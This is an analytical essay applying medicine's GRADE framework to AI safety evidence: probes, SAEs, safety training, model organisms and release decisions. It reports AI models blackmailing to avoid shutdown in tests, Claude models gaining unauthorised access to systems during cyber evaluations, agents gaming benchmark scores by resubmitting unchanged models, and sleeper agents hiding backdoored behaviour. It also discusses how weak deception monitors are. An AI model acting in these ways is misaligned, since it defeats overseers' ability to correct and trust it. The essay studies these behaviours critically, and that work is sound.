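Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were for a time among the most popular tools in interpretability. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in interpretability at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

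Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs initially looked promising for tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. The researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones even in difficult conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

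Part of the trouble was that developers had judged SAEs by a surrogate outcome, how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. Newer designs did this better, but according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that score may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. People had also been reassured by SAE features that were easy to label, but Joshi and colleagues cite research in which automatic labelling scored well even on random structure.

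These results lower certainty that SAEs help detect harmful prompts, and they are also fairly direct evidence that SAEs have no important advantage over probes that need less compute. For other uses, such as exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for, the evidence is indirect, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. Rejecting every SAE finding would repeat the mistake of the guideline writers who extended the CAST warning to drugs and patients that the trial had not covered.

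DeepMind's change of priorities was also a decision about how to spend researchers' time, and such decisions depend on what else the researchers could work on as well as on the evidence. Another team could accept the same results and reasonably keep working on SAEs.

Some researchers now favour a "pragmatic" approach, judging interpretability more by its success on measurable tasks than by whether its explanations are true. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one. Their objection is fair, but success on a practical task is still a better surrogate than reproducing activations because it is closer to the outcome.

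### A deception probe as a diagnostic test

Probes did well in the SAE studies, and several groups have trained them to detect deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model. Probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models that were trained to reason.

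Probes can also fail when the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on standard tests but failed on data unlike their training examples. Training on more varied styles of writing largely solved this. The probes then scored about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, using the same index as for evaluation awareness earlier, where 1 is perfect. But the models in these experiments deceived because researchers had told them to, so it is still unknown whether the probes would detect a model that deceives without being told to.

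A deception probe is in effect a diagnostic test, and medicine has a lot of experience assessing those. GRADE reviewers assess a diagnostic test from studies that compare it with a reference standard, the best available way of telling who has the disease. The two most important numbers are sensitivity, the share of ill people the test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Reviewers rate their certainty in each number separately, using the same five reasons for rating down.

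In GRADE, studies of diagnostic accuracy can start at high certainty without randomisation if they enrol patients whose diagnosis is in doubt and check all of them against the reference standard. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers will overstate the test's accuracy because it leaves out the difficult cases. GRADE also treats accuracy as a surrogate for patient benefit, since a correct diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better treatment.

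*AgentDecept* (2026) reports the numbers needed to look at a probe this way. The researchers took records of Google's Gemini working as an agent under pressure, replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an index of 0.979.

A monitor needs a threshold for raising the alarm. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

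### When deception is rare

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 one-turn tasks, and the falsification probe works as well as it did in *AgentDecept* at the 2% setting. The base rates below (the share of tasks that involve deception) are invented.

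| Tasks with deception | Deceptive tasks caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,680 | 1,800 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 568 | 1,980 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |

If 1 task in 1,000 is deceptive, staff would have to investigate about 36 alarms to find one real case, and they would still miss 43 of every 100 deceptive tasks.

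Tightening the threshold to the 1% setting would lower the chance that an alarm is real from 2.8% to 1.9%. False alarms would fall by half, to 999, but the probe would catch only 19 deceptive tasks instead of 57.

Real tasks also have more than one turn, and *AgentDecept* reports the false positive rate per turn but the detection rate per run. If each honest task had ten neutral turns and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The monitor would then flag more than 18,000 honest tasks, and only about 0.3% of the flagged tasks would be deceptive. Errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would somewhat reduce the number of honest tasks flagged.

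The probe is still useful. In the one-turn example, a task that sets off the alarm is about 28 times as likely to be deceptive as a task picked at random. A company could use the probe to choose which tasks deserve a slower, more expensive check, as doctors follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. It should be more careful about what it concludes when the probe raises no alarm, because the chance of deception then falls only from 0.1% to about 0.04%.

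### Rating two claims about probes

The ratings below are illustrative, and none of the probe studies used GRADE. The modest claim is that probes on larger models' activations can distinguish staged deception from honesty better than chance. The ambitious claim is that a probe-based monitor will catch at least half (an invented threshold) of deceptive tasks in deployment, while wrongly flagging 2% of neutral turns.

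Both claims start at high certainty. The modest one is only that two things go together, so it doesn't need a randomised experiment, as in the cereal example. The ambitious one is about how accurate a test is.

The labels are the most likely source of bias. When researchers tell a model to deceive, they know which answers were supposed to be deceptive. But in *AgentDecept* the label depends on a judgement about the run, and a judge and a probe could both be reacting to text that merely looks false. Such bias would matter more for the ambitious claim, which relies on that study's figures. Without evidence that the labels are wrong, however, a reviewer could leave both ratings unchanged.

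The results are inconsistent, ranging from chance to near perfection. For the modest claim, there are good explanations for this: small models gave poor results, and so did probes trained on a narrow range of text. The second explanation is convincing because performance recovered when the researchers varied the training data. The same fragility is a reason to doubt the ambitious claim, but reviewers should count it only once, under indirectness.

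Indirectness doesn't affect the modest claim, which describes what researchers tested. It seriously weakens the ambitious claim, and lowering that claim's certainty rating by two levels seems right. The deception was staged or took place under artificial pressure, and the model may have recognised the test. Most of the deceptive runs in *AgentDecept* involved falsification, so they are weaker evidence about a model that simply withholds information. The probe also read GLM's activations while GLM processed Gemini's records, so it had no access to what Gemini itself had computed. That doesn't matter if a company plans to have one model read another's work, but it is a big problem if the company hopes to catch a model concealing what it knows.

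Imprecision also affects only the ambitious claim. The detection rates in *AgentDecept* match 21 out of 37, 7 out of 37 and 14 out of 39, which suggests that it had only about 40 deceptive runs. With 21 detections out of 37, the 95% interval for the main rate would be about 41% to 71%. This interval includes the 50% threshold, so the rating drops another level.

Publication bias is undetected. Researchers have published several disappointing results, including DeepMind's.

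| | Probes can detect staged deception better than chance | A monitor will catch at least half of deception in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two levels |
| Imprecision | No change | Down one level |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Certainty | High | Very low |

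The high rating depends on the claim being modest. The failures on unfamiliar text would count against a stronger claim, such as that probes are at least 95% accurate on any style of writing.

A developer could remove much of the indirectness by testing a probe on its own model in real use, but finding enough deception would be difficult. If the probe still caught about 57% of cases, the developer would need roughly 200 deceptive cases to keep the confidence interval above 50%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 200,000 tasks, and someone would have to identify the deceptive ones without relying on the probe.

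### Proposals to audit the field

In a pilot study of how far interpretability papers go beyond their evidence, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. In a typical mismatch, researchers trained a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count.

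Language models did the main coding, and agreement between seven of them was only moderate. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The main lesson for a GRADE reviewer is not to copy the claim to be rated from a paper's abstract. A correctly worded finding can still deserve a high rating.

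Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who removes a component and sees the output change may be assuming that the removal did not affect the output through some other pathway. None of the ten papers had a section setting out such assumptions. Five used a good score on some measure to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for the score to support it, and three did this in part. The two that did not do this were both critiques of existing methods.

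One person coded these papers, which the researchers had chosen deliberately. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. However, they read only abstracts and basic details, so they were very unlikely to find one even if it existed. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a good score as causal support, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders (kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 across the four questions).

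Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. This would help reviewers update ratings. Lin and Liu give the example of a study that found about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. That finding undermined an assumption that earlier SAE papers had made but never stated, so readers of those papers could not easily see which conclusions were affected.

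In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues proposed a system for tracking the evidence and assumptions that each interpretability claim depends on, citing GRADE as a precedent. Their paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both were partly right. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert people who follow them.

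The proposal includes letter grades only as an example in an appendix. The grades run from A to E and rate one property, whether a circuit is free of unnecessary parts. A computer would combine several measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and cut-offs such as 0.95 and 0.90 would determine the letter. Readers would learn less from a "C" than from a GRADE rating unless the reasons came with it.

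Lan and colleagues also tried out a ten-item checklist by having a language model apply it to an example explanation of the sentence-completion task that Mahale studied. The explanation passed eight items, including those on evidence from interventions and comparisons with random baselines. It failed the two on whether the result would hold with different random seeds and different ways of breaking ties. No item covered whether the circuit would change if the analyst measured the effect differently, although the choice of measure mattered most for Mahale's statements. Lan and colleagues say that a checklist should never be the final word on a study, and they expect theirs to change as researchers find new problems.

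## How should evidence from safety training be rated?

Developers' main evidence that safety training worked is usually a set of test results from before and after. These results have all the weaknesses of the tests, and the training may also have taught the model little more than how to pass them.

Researchers also study safety training in model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw to study. Reviewers should rate the claim that training removed a bad behaviour from a real model separately from the claim that a result in a model organism applies to real models.

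### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. In the main experiments, the researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then ran three tests that tempted each copy to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

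| Additional training data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 records of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar records in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A dataset of that kind almost three times as large | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

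Models trained on the last two datasets did about equally well on the three tests but differed in a broader automated audit, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have missed the difference. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like temptations did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice chats had the best overall score.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like prompts risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The arrhythmia drugs in CAST similarly suppressed the extra heartbeats that doctors were watching but did not prevent deaths.

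### Rating two claims from the same data

The illustrative ratings below concern the advice chats. The narrow claim is that this training makes Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less on the three tests. The broad claim is that the training would at least halve serious misbehaviour in deployment, where halving is an invented threshold.

Both claims start at high certainty, because the researchers trained copies of one model on different data and gave them the same tests. They tried many datasets and highlighted the best, which tends to exaggerate the best result. But chance is much more likely to explain a drop from 3% to 1% than a drop from 22% to 1%, so neither risk of bias nor imprecision seems serious. Anthropic was assessing its own model, but it also published the disappointing results, so publication bias is undetected.

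Indirectness affects only the broad claim. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it had not read about that test. It could still have recognised the scenario as artificial without saying so. Anthropic admits it can't rule this out in its simulated audits.

The tests may also exaggerate the original problem. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model may misbehave less in ordinary work than in the tests, leaving less for the training to fix.

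On the other hand, the advice chats were very different from the tests. The user faced the dilemma, and the AI had no tools and took no action. The training could therefore improve the test scores only by changing behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, and it improved the audit results as well. A reviewer who gave this a lot of weight could lower the rating by only one level, but two seems safer while all the evidence comes from simulations.

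| | Less misbehaviour on the three tests | At least half as much misbehaviour removed in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two levels |
| Imprecision | No change | No change |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Certainty | High | Low |

The broader audit showed no improvement from the training on test-like temptations, so reviewers would have to rate their certainty that this training makes *little difference* in deployment instead. That certainty would also be low after the same deduction for indirectness.

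Real incidents are more direct evidence than simulations. In 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. The incidents count against any claim that the new training prevents harmful autonomous action in general, but they don't weaken the evidence about blackmail, because hacking during a cybersecurity evaluation is a different failure.

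### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

Anthropic's blackmail study covers one family of models and a few scenarios. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

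For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They kept improving their methods for up to two days. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

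(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% honest answers has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another gives 40%, while closing half of each gives 50%.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the simulated conversations run with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found about narrow training.

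These results make it more likely that safety training can have effects beyond the tests it targets. Other studies support this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Anthropic found that training on simple one-turn chats could improve a model's behaviour in complex agent tasks if it had first been trained on a description of its intended values. But all these studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so their results could agree because the researchers overlooked the same problem.

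Consistent results for one training method don't guarantee consistent results for another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to be more consistent with itself. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. A reviewer should rate the evidence for each type of failure separately, since an average would hide the increase in sycophancy.

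Chen and colleagues add less on directness, because most of their target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters and the audits were simulations. In their most realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

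In that experiment, though, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The 65% is also the best result from more than 50 attempts. As a useful precaution, the researchers rejected any version that became more aware of being tested.

Selecting the best attempt also affects the comparison with people. Anthropic says that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the people had to submit a single idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result for a given type of failure was the best of roughly 150 methods. The comparison is weak evidence of how well safety training works in deployment.

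The agents sometimes cheated as well. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using fixed benchmarks to define success, but someone still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured the right thing.

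A reviewer could be more confident that test results will be consistent and still keep a rating of low certainty for the claim that training halves misbehaviour in deployment.

### Does the behaviour come back?

A model can pass its tests after safety training and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that caused the misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving dangerous medical advice.

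The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell to nearly zero, but it was 0.41% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. That would be acceptable to a developer whose threshold was 1% but not to one whose threshold was 0.1%.

The gap was much larger when they mixed the bad data with harmless data from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer as code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

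In GRADE's terms, finding no misbehaviour on standard questions is indirect evidence about how a model behaves on prompts that contain such cues, so a reviewer should check whether the testers tried prompts resembling the suspect training data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that these remedies can still be worthwhile, because they often reduce misbehaviour even when the cues are present.

Later training can also undo a fix. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could bring back harmful behaviour while output quality held steady or improved, so a developer who monitored only quality would not notice. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that teaching models to use a search tool made their search queries up to 68.6% less safe, though only when testers forced the model to search before it could refuse.

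The method used to suppress the behaviour seems to matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models trained to refuse certain questions with models that had undergone "unlearning", which is meant to remove the influence of the unwanted data. When both were then trained on text with similar sentence structures, the models trained to refuse recovered almost all the suppressed content within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered less.

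Other fixes have lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But this was an easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless. Training for another purpose would be a harder test, and *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which safety training persisted in AI agents after further training to make them helpful.

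Researchers can easily overestimate how much of a fix has worn off. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained not to be swayed by cues in a prompt. After harmless fine-tuning, versions of one model, Gemma, appeared to lose 19% to 45% of the improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the untreated model follow cues more. After subtracting that increase, the researchers could not distinguish the loss from zero.

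Suppose an untreated model follows cues 40% of the time and a treated one 10%, and that after fine-tuning the rates are 46% and 16%. Subtracting the treated rate from the untreated rate gives 30 points both before and after fine-tuning, so the treatment works as well as it did before. Without the untreated model for comparison, the treatment would seem to have lost a fifth of its effect. A developer who cares only about the final rate should still worry about the rise to 16%.

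Certainty that a fix will survive later training should be low unless someone has tested the final model. Studies have reached conflicting findings, perhaps because the later training differed, but they also used different models, failures and measures. This inconsistency justifies lowering the rating by one level. The rating should drop another level for indirectness if the developer plans a kind of training that nobody has tested with that fix.

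### How GRADE rates animal studies

Model organisms in AI safety raise a problem similar to one medicine faces when it uses animal experiments to predict effects in people. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* (Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues, 2018) adapts GRADE to such experiments. Reviewers first write the question about patients, then a matching question about animals that specifies the species, the method of producing the disease, the treatment and the outcomes.

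Randomised animal experiments start at high certainty, and reviewers can lower the rating for the usual five reasons. Reviewers assess indirectness in two steps. They first ask how well the experiments match the question about animals, and then how well the results are likely to carry over to patients.

Hooijmans and colleagues tried this on studies of probiotics for severe acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). In three studies with a total of 102 rats, probiotics appeared to roughly halve the odds of death (odds ratio 0.54, 95% interval 0.24 to 1.22). The reviewers lowered the certainty rating by one level for risk of bias, because the studies reported too little about their methods, and by another for imprecision.

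The reviewers lowered the rating by a third level for indirectness. In most of the animal studies, researchers gave the probiotics before making the animals ill, whereas doctors would give them to patients who already had pancreatitis. The final rating was very low, and the reviewers thought it was probably too soon to start trials in people.

A treatment is more likely to work in people if different species respond to it in the same way. Hooijmans and colleagues suggest that reviewers might raise the rating for such consistency, but leave open whether it should instead count under inconsistency or indirectness.

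Animal evidence usually receives low certainty ratings. *Bone physiological adaptations to whole-body vibration in mouse models* rates the evidence for all its outcomes low or very low and describes this as common for such studies. *Marine-Derived Natural Compounds in Respiratory Diseases* treats indirectness as inherent in animal evidence. If reviewers of AI evidence treated indirectness as inherent in model organisms too, even the best experiments would lose at least one level of certainty for any claim about real models.

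### From model organisms to real models

The best-known model organisms are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that these models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then pursued a harmful goal. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour.

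Following Hooijmans and colleagues, a reviewer would write two questions. The first, about the model organism, is whether safety training removes a behaviour that researchers have planted. The second, about real models, is whether it would remove deception that developed during ordinary training. The experiments provide direct evidence on the first question, but their relevance to the second depends on how similar the planted behaviour is to deception that develops naturally.

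Researchers have started to test how much the method of planting a quirk matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

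They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability methods. Their success depended strongly on how they had trained the model organism, and no training method made detection consistently easier across quirks, models and tools. But the quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had built them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The usual approach of adding a quirk to a finished model may therefore make interpretability tools look better than they are.

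The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 openly available models for emergent misalignment. It found that the misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned the task, and attributed it to overtraining. A developer who stops training earlier might never see it, so model organisms made by overtraining could exaggerate the danger of ordinary fine-tuning.

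Other results give more reason to think that findings from model organisms apply to real models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three separately trained model organisms. Their internal activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered models. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and others, who found that a model showed misalignment only in certain contexts after standard safety training.

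The following ratings are again illustrative, and assume that the reviewer found no other serious flaws in the experiments.

| Claim | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour | High | A clear demonstration is enough to show that something is possible |
| Safety training would fail to remove deception that arose in ordinary training | Low | Down two levels for indirectness |
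| An interpretability tool that finds planted flaws would find natural ones about as often | Very low | Down two levels for indirectness and one for inconsistency |

The high rating is useful because developers sometimes argue that a behaviour must be gone if they trained against it and the model now passes its tests. The sleeper agents undercut that argument by showing that hidden behaviour can survive such training, though they don't show how likely this is in any particular model.

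### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Pancreatitis occurs in people, so researchers can compare a sick rat with a sick patient and see how the rat's disease differs. AI researchers can make similar comparisons for some kinds of deception that occur in ordinary models. But sleeper agents with long-term hidden goals have no well-documented natural counterpart, so researchers can't check how realistic the planted ones are. Medical researchers can also look back at which animal results held up in patients, but there is hardly any such record for AI model organisms.

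Agreement between AI models is also weaker evidence than agreement between species. The FDA often requires tests of a new drug in a rodent and a non-rodent because their bodies differ in ways that might affect their response. Two language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and then been trained in similar ways. If both respond to safety training in the same way, their shared history could be the reason, and a future model with a different history might respond differently. Reviewers should be slow to raise a rating for this kind of agreement.

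Model organisms have one advantage over animals. A rat differs biologically from a patient, but researchers can copy the model that a developer plans to release and plant a flaw in the copy. This removes much of the mismatch between the population studied and the population of interest, leaving the artificial flaw as the main source of indirectness.

Researchers can also make dozens of organisms and measure how much a result depends on the way they planted the flaw, as Szablewski and colleagues did. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that checking whether lessons from organisms hold in other kinds of training takes relatively few resources, because they all involve fine-tuning language models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging organisms on several criteria, including whether their activations and written reasoning look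 natural. If a result held in realistic organisms made in several ways from the model in question, a reviewer could reasonably lower the rating by one level for indirectness instead of two.

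## What should a decision-maker do with a low or moderate rating?

A developer with only low certainty that its safety training works in deployment still has to decide whether to release the model. GRADE sets no minimum rating for such decisions. Panels consider the certainty of the evidence alongside several other factors in a step called Evidence to Decision.

### From a rating to a recommendation

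*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), the last article in the BMJ series, describes this step. Panels start with what patients value and set a minimal important difference for each outcome. They then weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms and burdens, and consider how certain the evidence is. A panel advising a whole population also considers costs, feasibility, equity and whether the people affected would accept the treatment.

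The panel makes a strong recommendation if the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones, and a conditional recommendation if the balance is less clear. Guyatt says that strong recommendations generally require high or moderate certainty, and that low certainty should lead to a conditional one "under all but special circumstances".

A recommendation usually depends on several outcomes, each with its own rating. Panels decide which outcomes are critical, meaning important enough to change the decision. The overall certainty is usually the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Suppose a panel has high certainty that a blood thinner prevents strokes but low certainty about how much bleeding it causes. The overall certainty is low, because enough bleeding could cancel out the benefit. Low certainty about mild nausea wouldn't lower the overall rating, because mild nausea is unlikely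 to change the decision.

The rule has an exception for weak evidence that could not change the decision. If the drug clearly prevents enough strokes to be worth taking, and may also prevent some heart attacks, the panel doesn't need to be surer about the heart attacks.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE describes five situations in which a panel can make a strong recommendation even though some of the critical evidence has low or very low certainty. The AI examples in this table are invented.

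| What the evidence shows | Strong recommendation | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| An option may help in a life-threatening situation | For it | Cutting off a model's access to a hospital network that it seems to be attacking |
| The benefit is uncertain, but serious harm or a very high cost is likely | Against it | Letting an agent manage patient records when it often deletes files and may not save any time |
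| Two options may work equally well, and one clearly does less harm or costs less | For the less harmful or cheaper one | Choosing between two monitors when one clearly flags far fewer innocent users |
| Two options clearly work equally well, and one may do more harm | Against the one that may do more harm | Choosing between two coding models when one may insert security flaws |
| An option has clear but modest benefits and may do catastrophic harm | Against it | Releasing a slightly better model that may help novices make a biological weapon |

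Three of the five lead to a recommendation against something. Only the first favours taking a chance on an unproven benefit, and it applies to patients who are otherwise likely to die or suffer serious harm. Few model releases are as urgent as treating a dying patient, though a developer could try to use the first situation to justify one, for instance by arguing that its model may speed up the search for new medicines.

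Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence much more often than the phrase "special circumstances" suggests. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 GRADE recommendations from eight national guidelines. Almost three quarters were strong, and 64% of those, or nearly half of all the recommendations, rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Most of these strong recommendations on weak evidence fitted one of the five situations, but no panel said so in its guideline, so readers had to work out for themselves whether the panel had a good reason.

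Panels that don't use GRADE may make inappropriate strong recommendations more often. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* classed 13 of 104 strong recommendations based on weak evidence as inappropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, compared with 485 of 504 in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. The two groups cover different kinds of treatment, so GRADE may not explain the whole difference.

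Some organisations label their guidelines "consensus based" when the evidence is poor. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* warns that panels writing these guidelines might not respect the link between the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation. An AI company would be doing something similar if it justified a release by its experts' agreement without rating the evidence they relied on.

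### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer deciding whether to release a new coding agent has high certainty that the agent saves programmers time, moderate certainty that it will refuse to help criminals break into networks, and low certainty that it won't sabotage its users' work. All three outcomes are critical, so the overall certainty is low, and more studies showing that programmers like the agent wouldn't raise it.

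GRADE compares options, and the developer has several. It could release the agent to everyone, release it to a few companies that check its work, or wait. The evidence may support one option better than another. For example, if human reviewers read all the code before anyone runs it, the developer doesn't need to be as sure that the agent never inserts a flaw.

The reasons for a rating also help a decision-maker choose between the options. If certainty is low because testers ran only 20 tasks, the developer can run more before release. If it's low because all the tests were simulations, more of them won't help much, but a small, closely watched release might. GRADE panels can similarly recommend that doctors use a treatment only as part of research. A trial release makes sense when the possible harms are limited and reversible. A developer can't safely use one to find out whether a model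 causes catastrophes, and it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them.

In medicine, a conditional recommendation usually leaves room for patients to make their own choices, and they bear most of the consequences. But when a company releases a model, many of the people it could harm will never have used it or agreed to the risk. Considerations such as equity and acceptability, which GRADE treats as secondary for an individual patient, should therefore count for more in release decisions.

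The fifth situation in the table requires some evidence of the harm, even if that evidence is weak. Without this requirement, it could rule out every release, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe. The size of the benefit matters too. If the new agent is only slightly better than the one already on sale, users lose little by waiting for better tests.

### A risk level is not a certainty rating

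AI developers often summarise their safety evidence as a level of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the company's August Risk Report for the basis. This assessment describes how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, but not how certain the evidence is.

Ratings of risk and ratings of certainty are easy to confuse, partly because "low" is reassuring only when it describes risk. A company could assess a model's risk as low after years of uneventful use, or after a week of tests that the model may have identified as tests. A decision-maker should be much more willing to rely on the first assessment.

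Doubts about evidence can also change the risk level itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Raising the level for this reason can be sensible. Suppose a company believes that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, then realises there is a 10% chance that its tests missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate should rise to:

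0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

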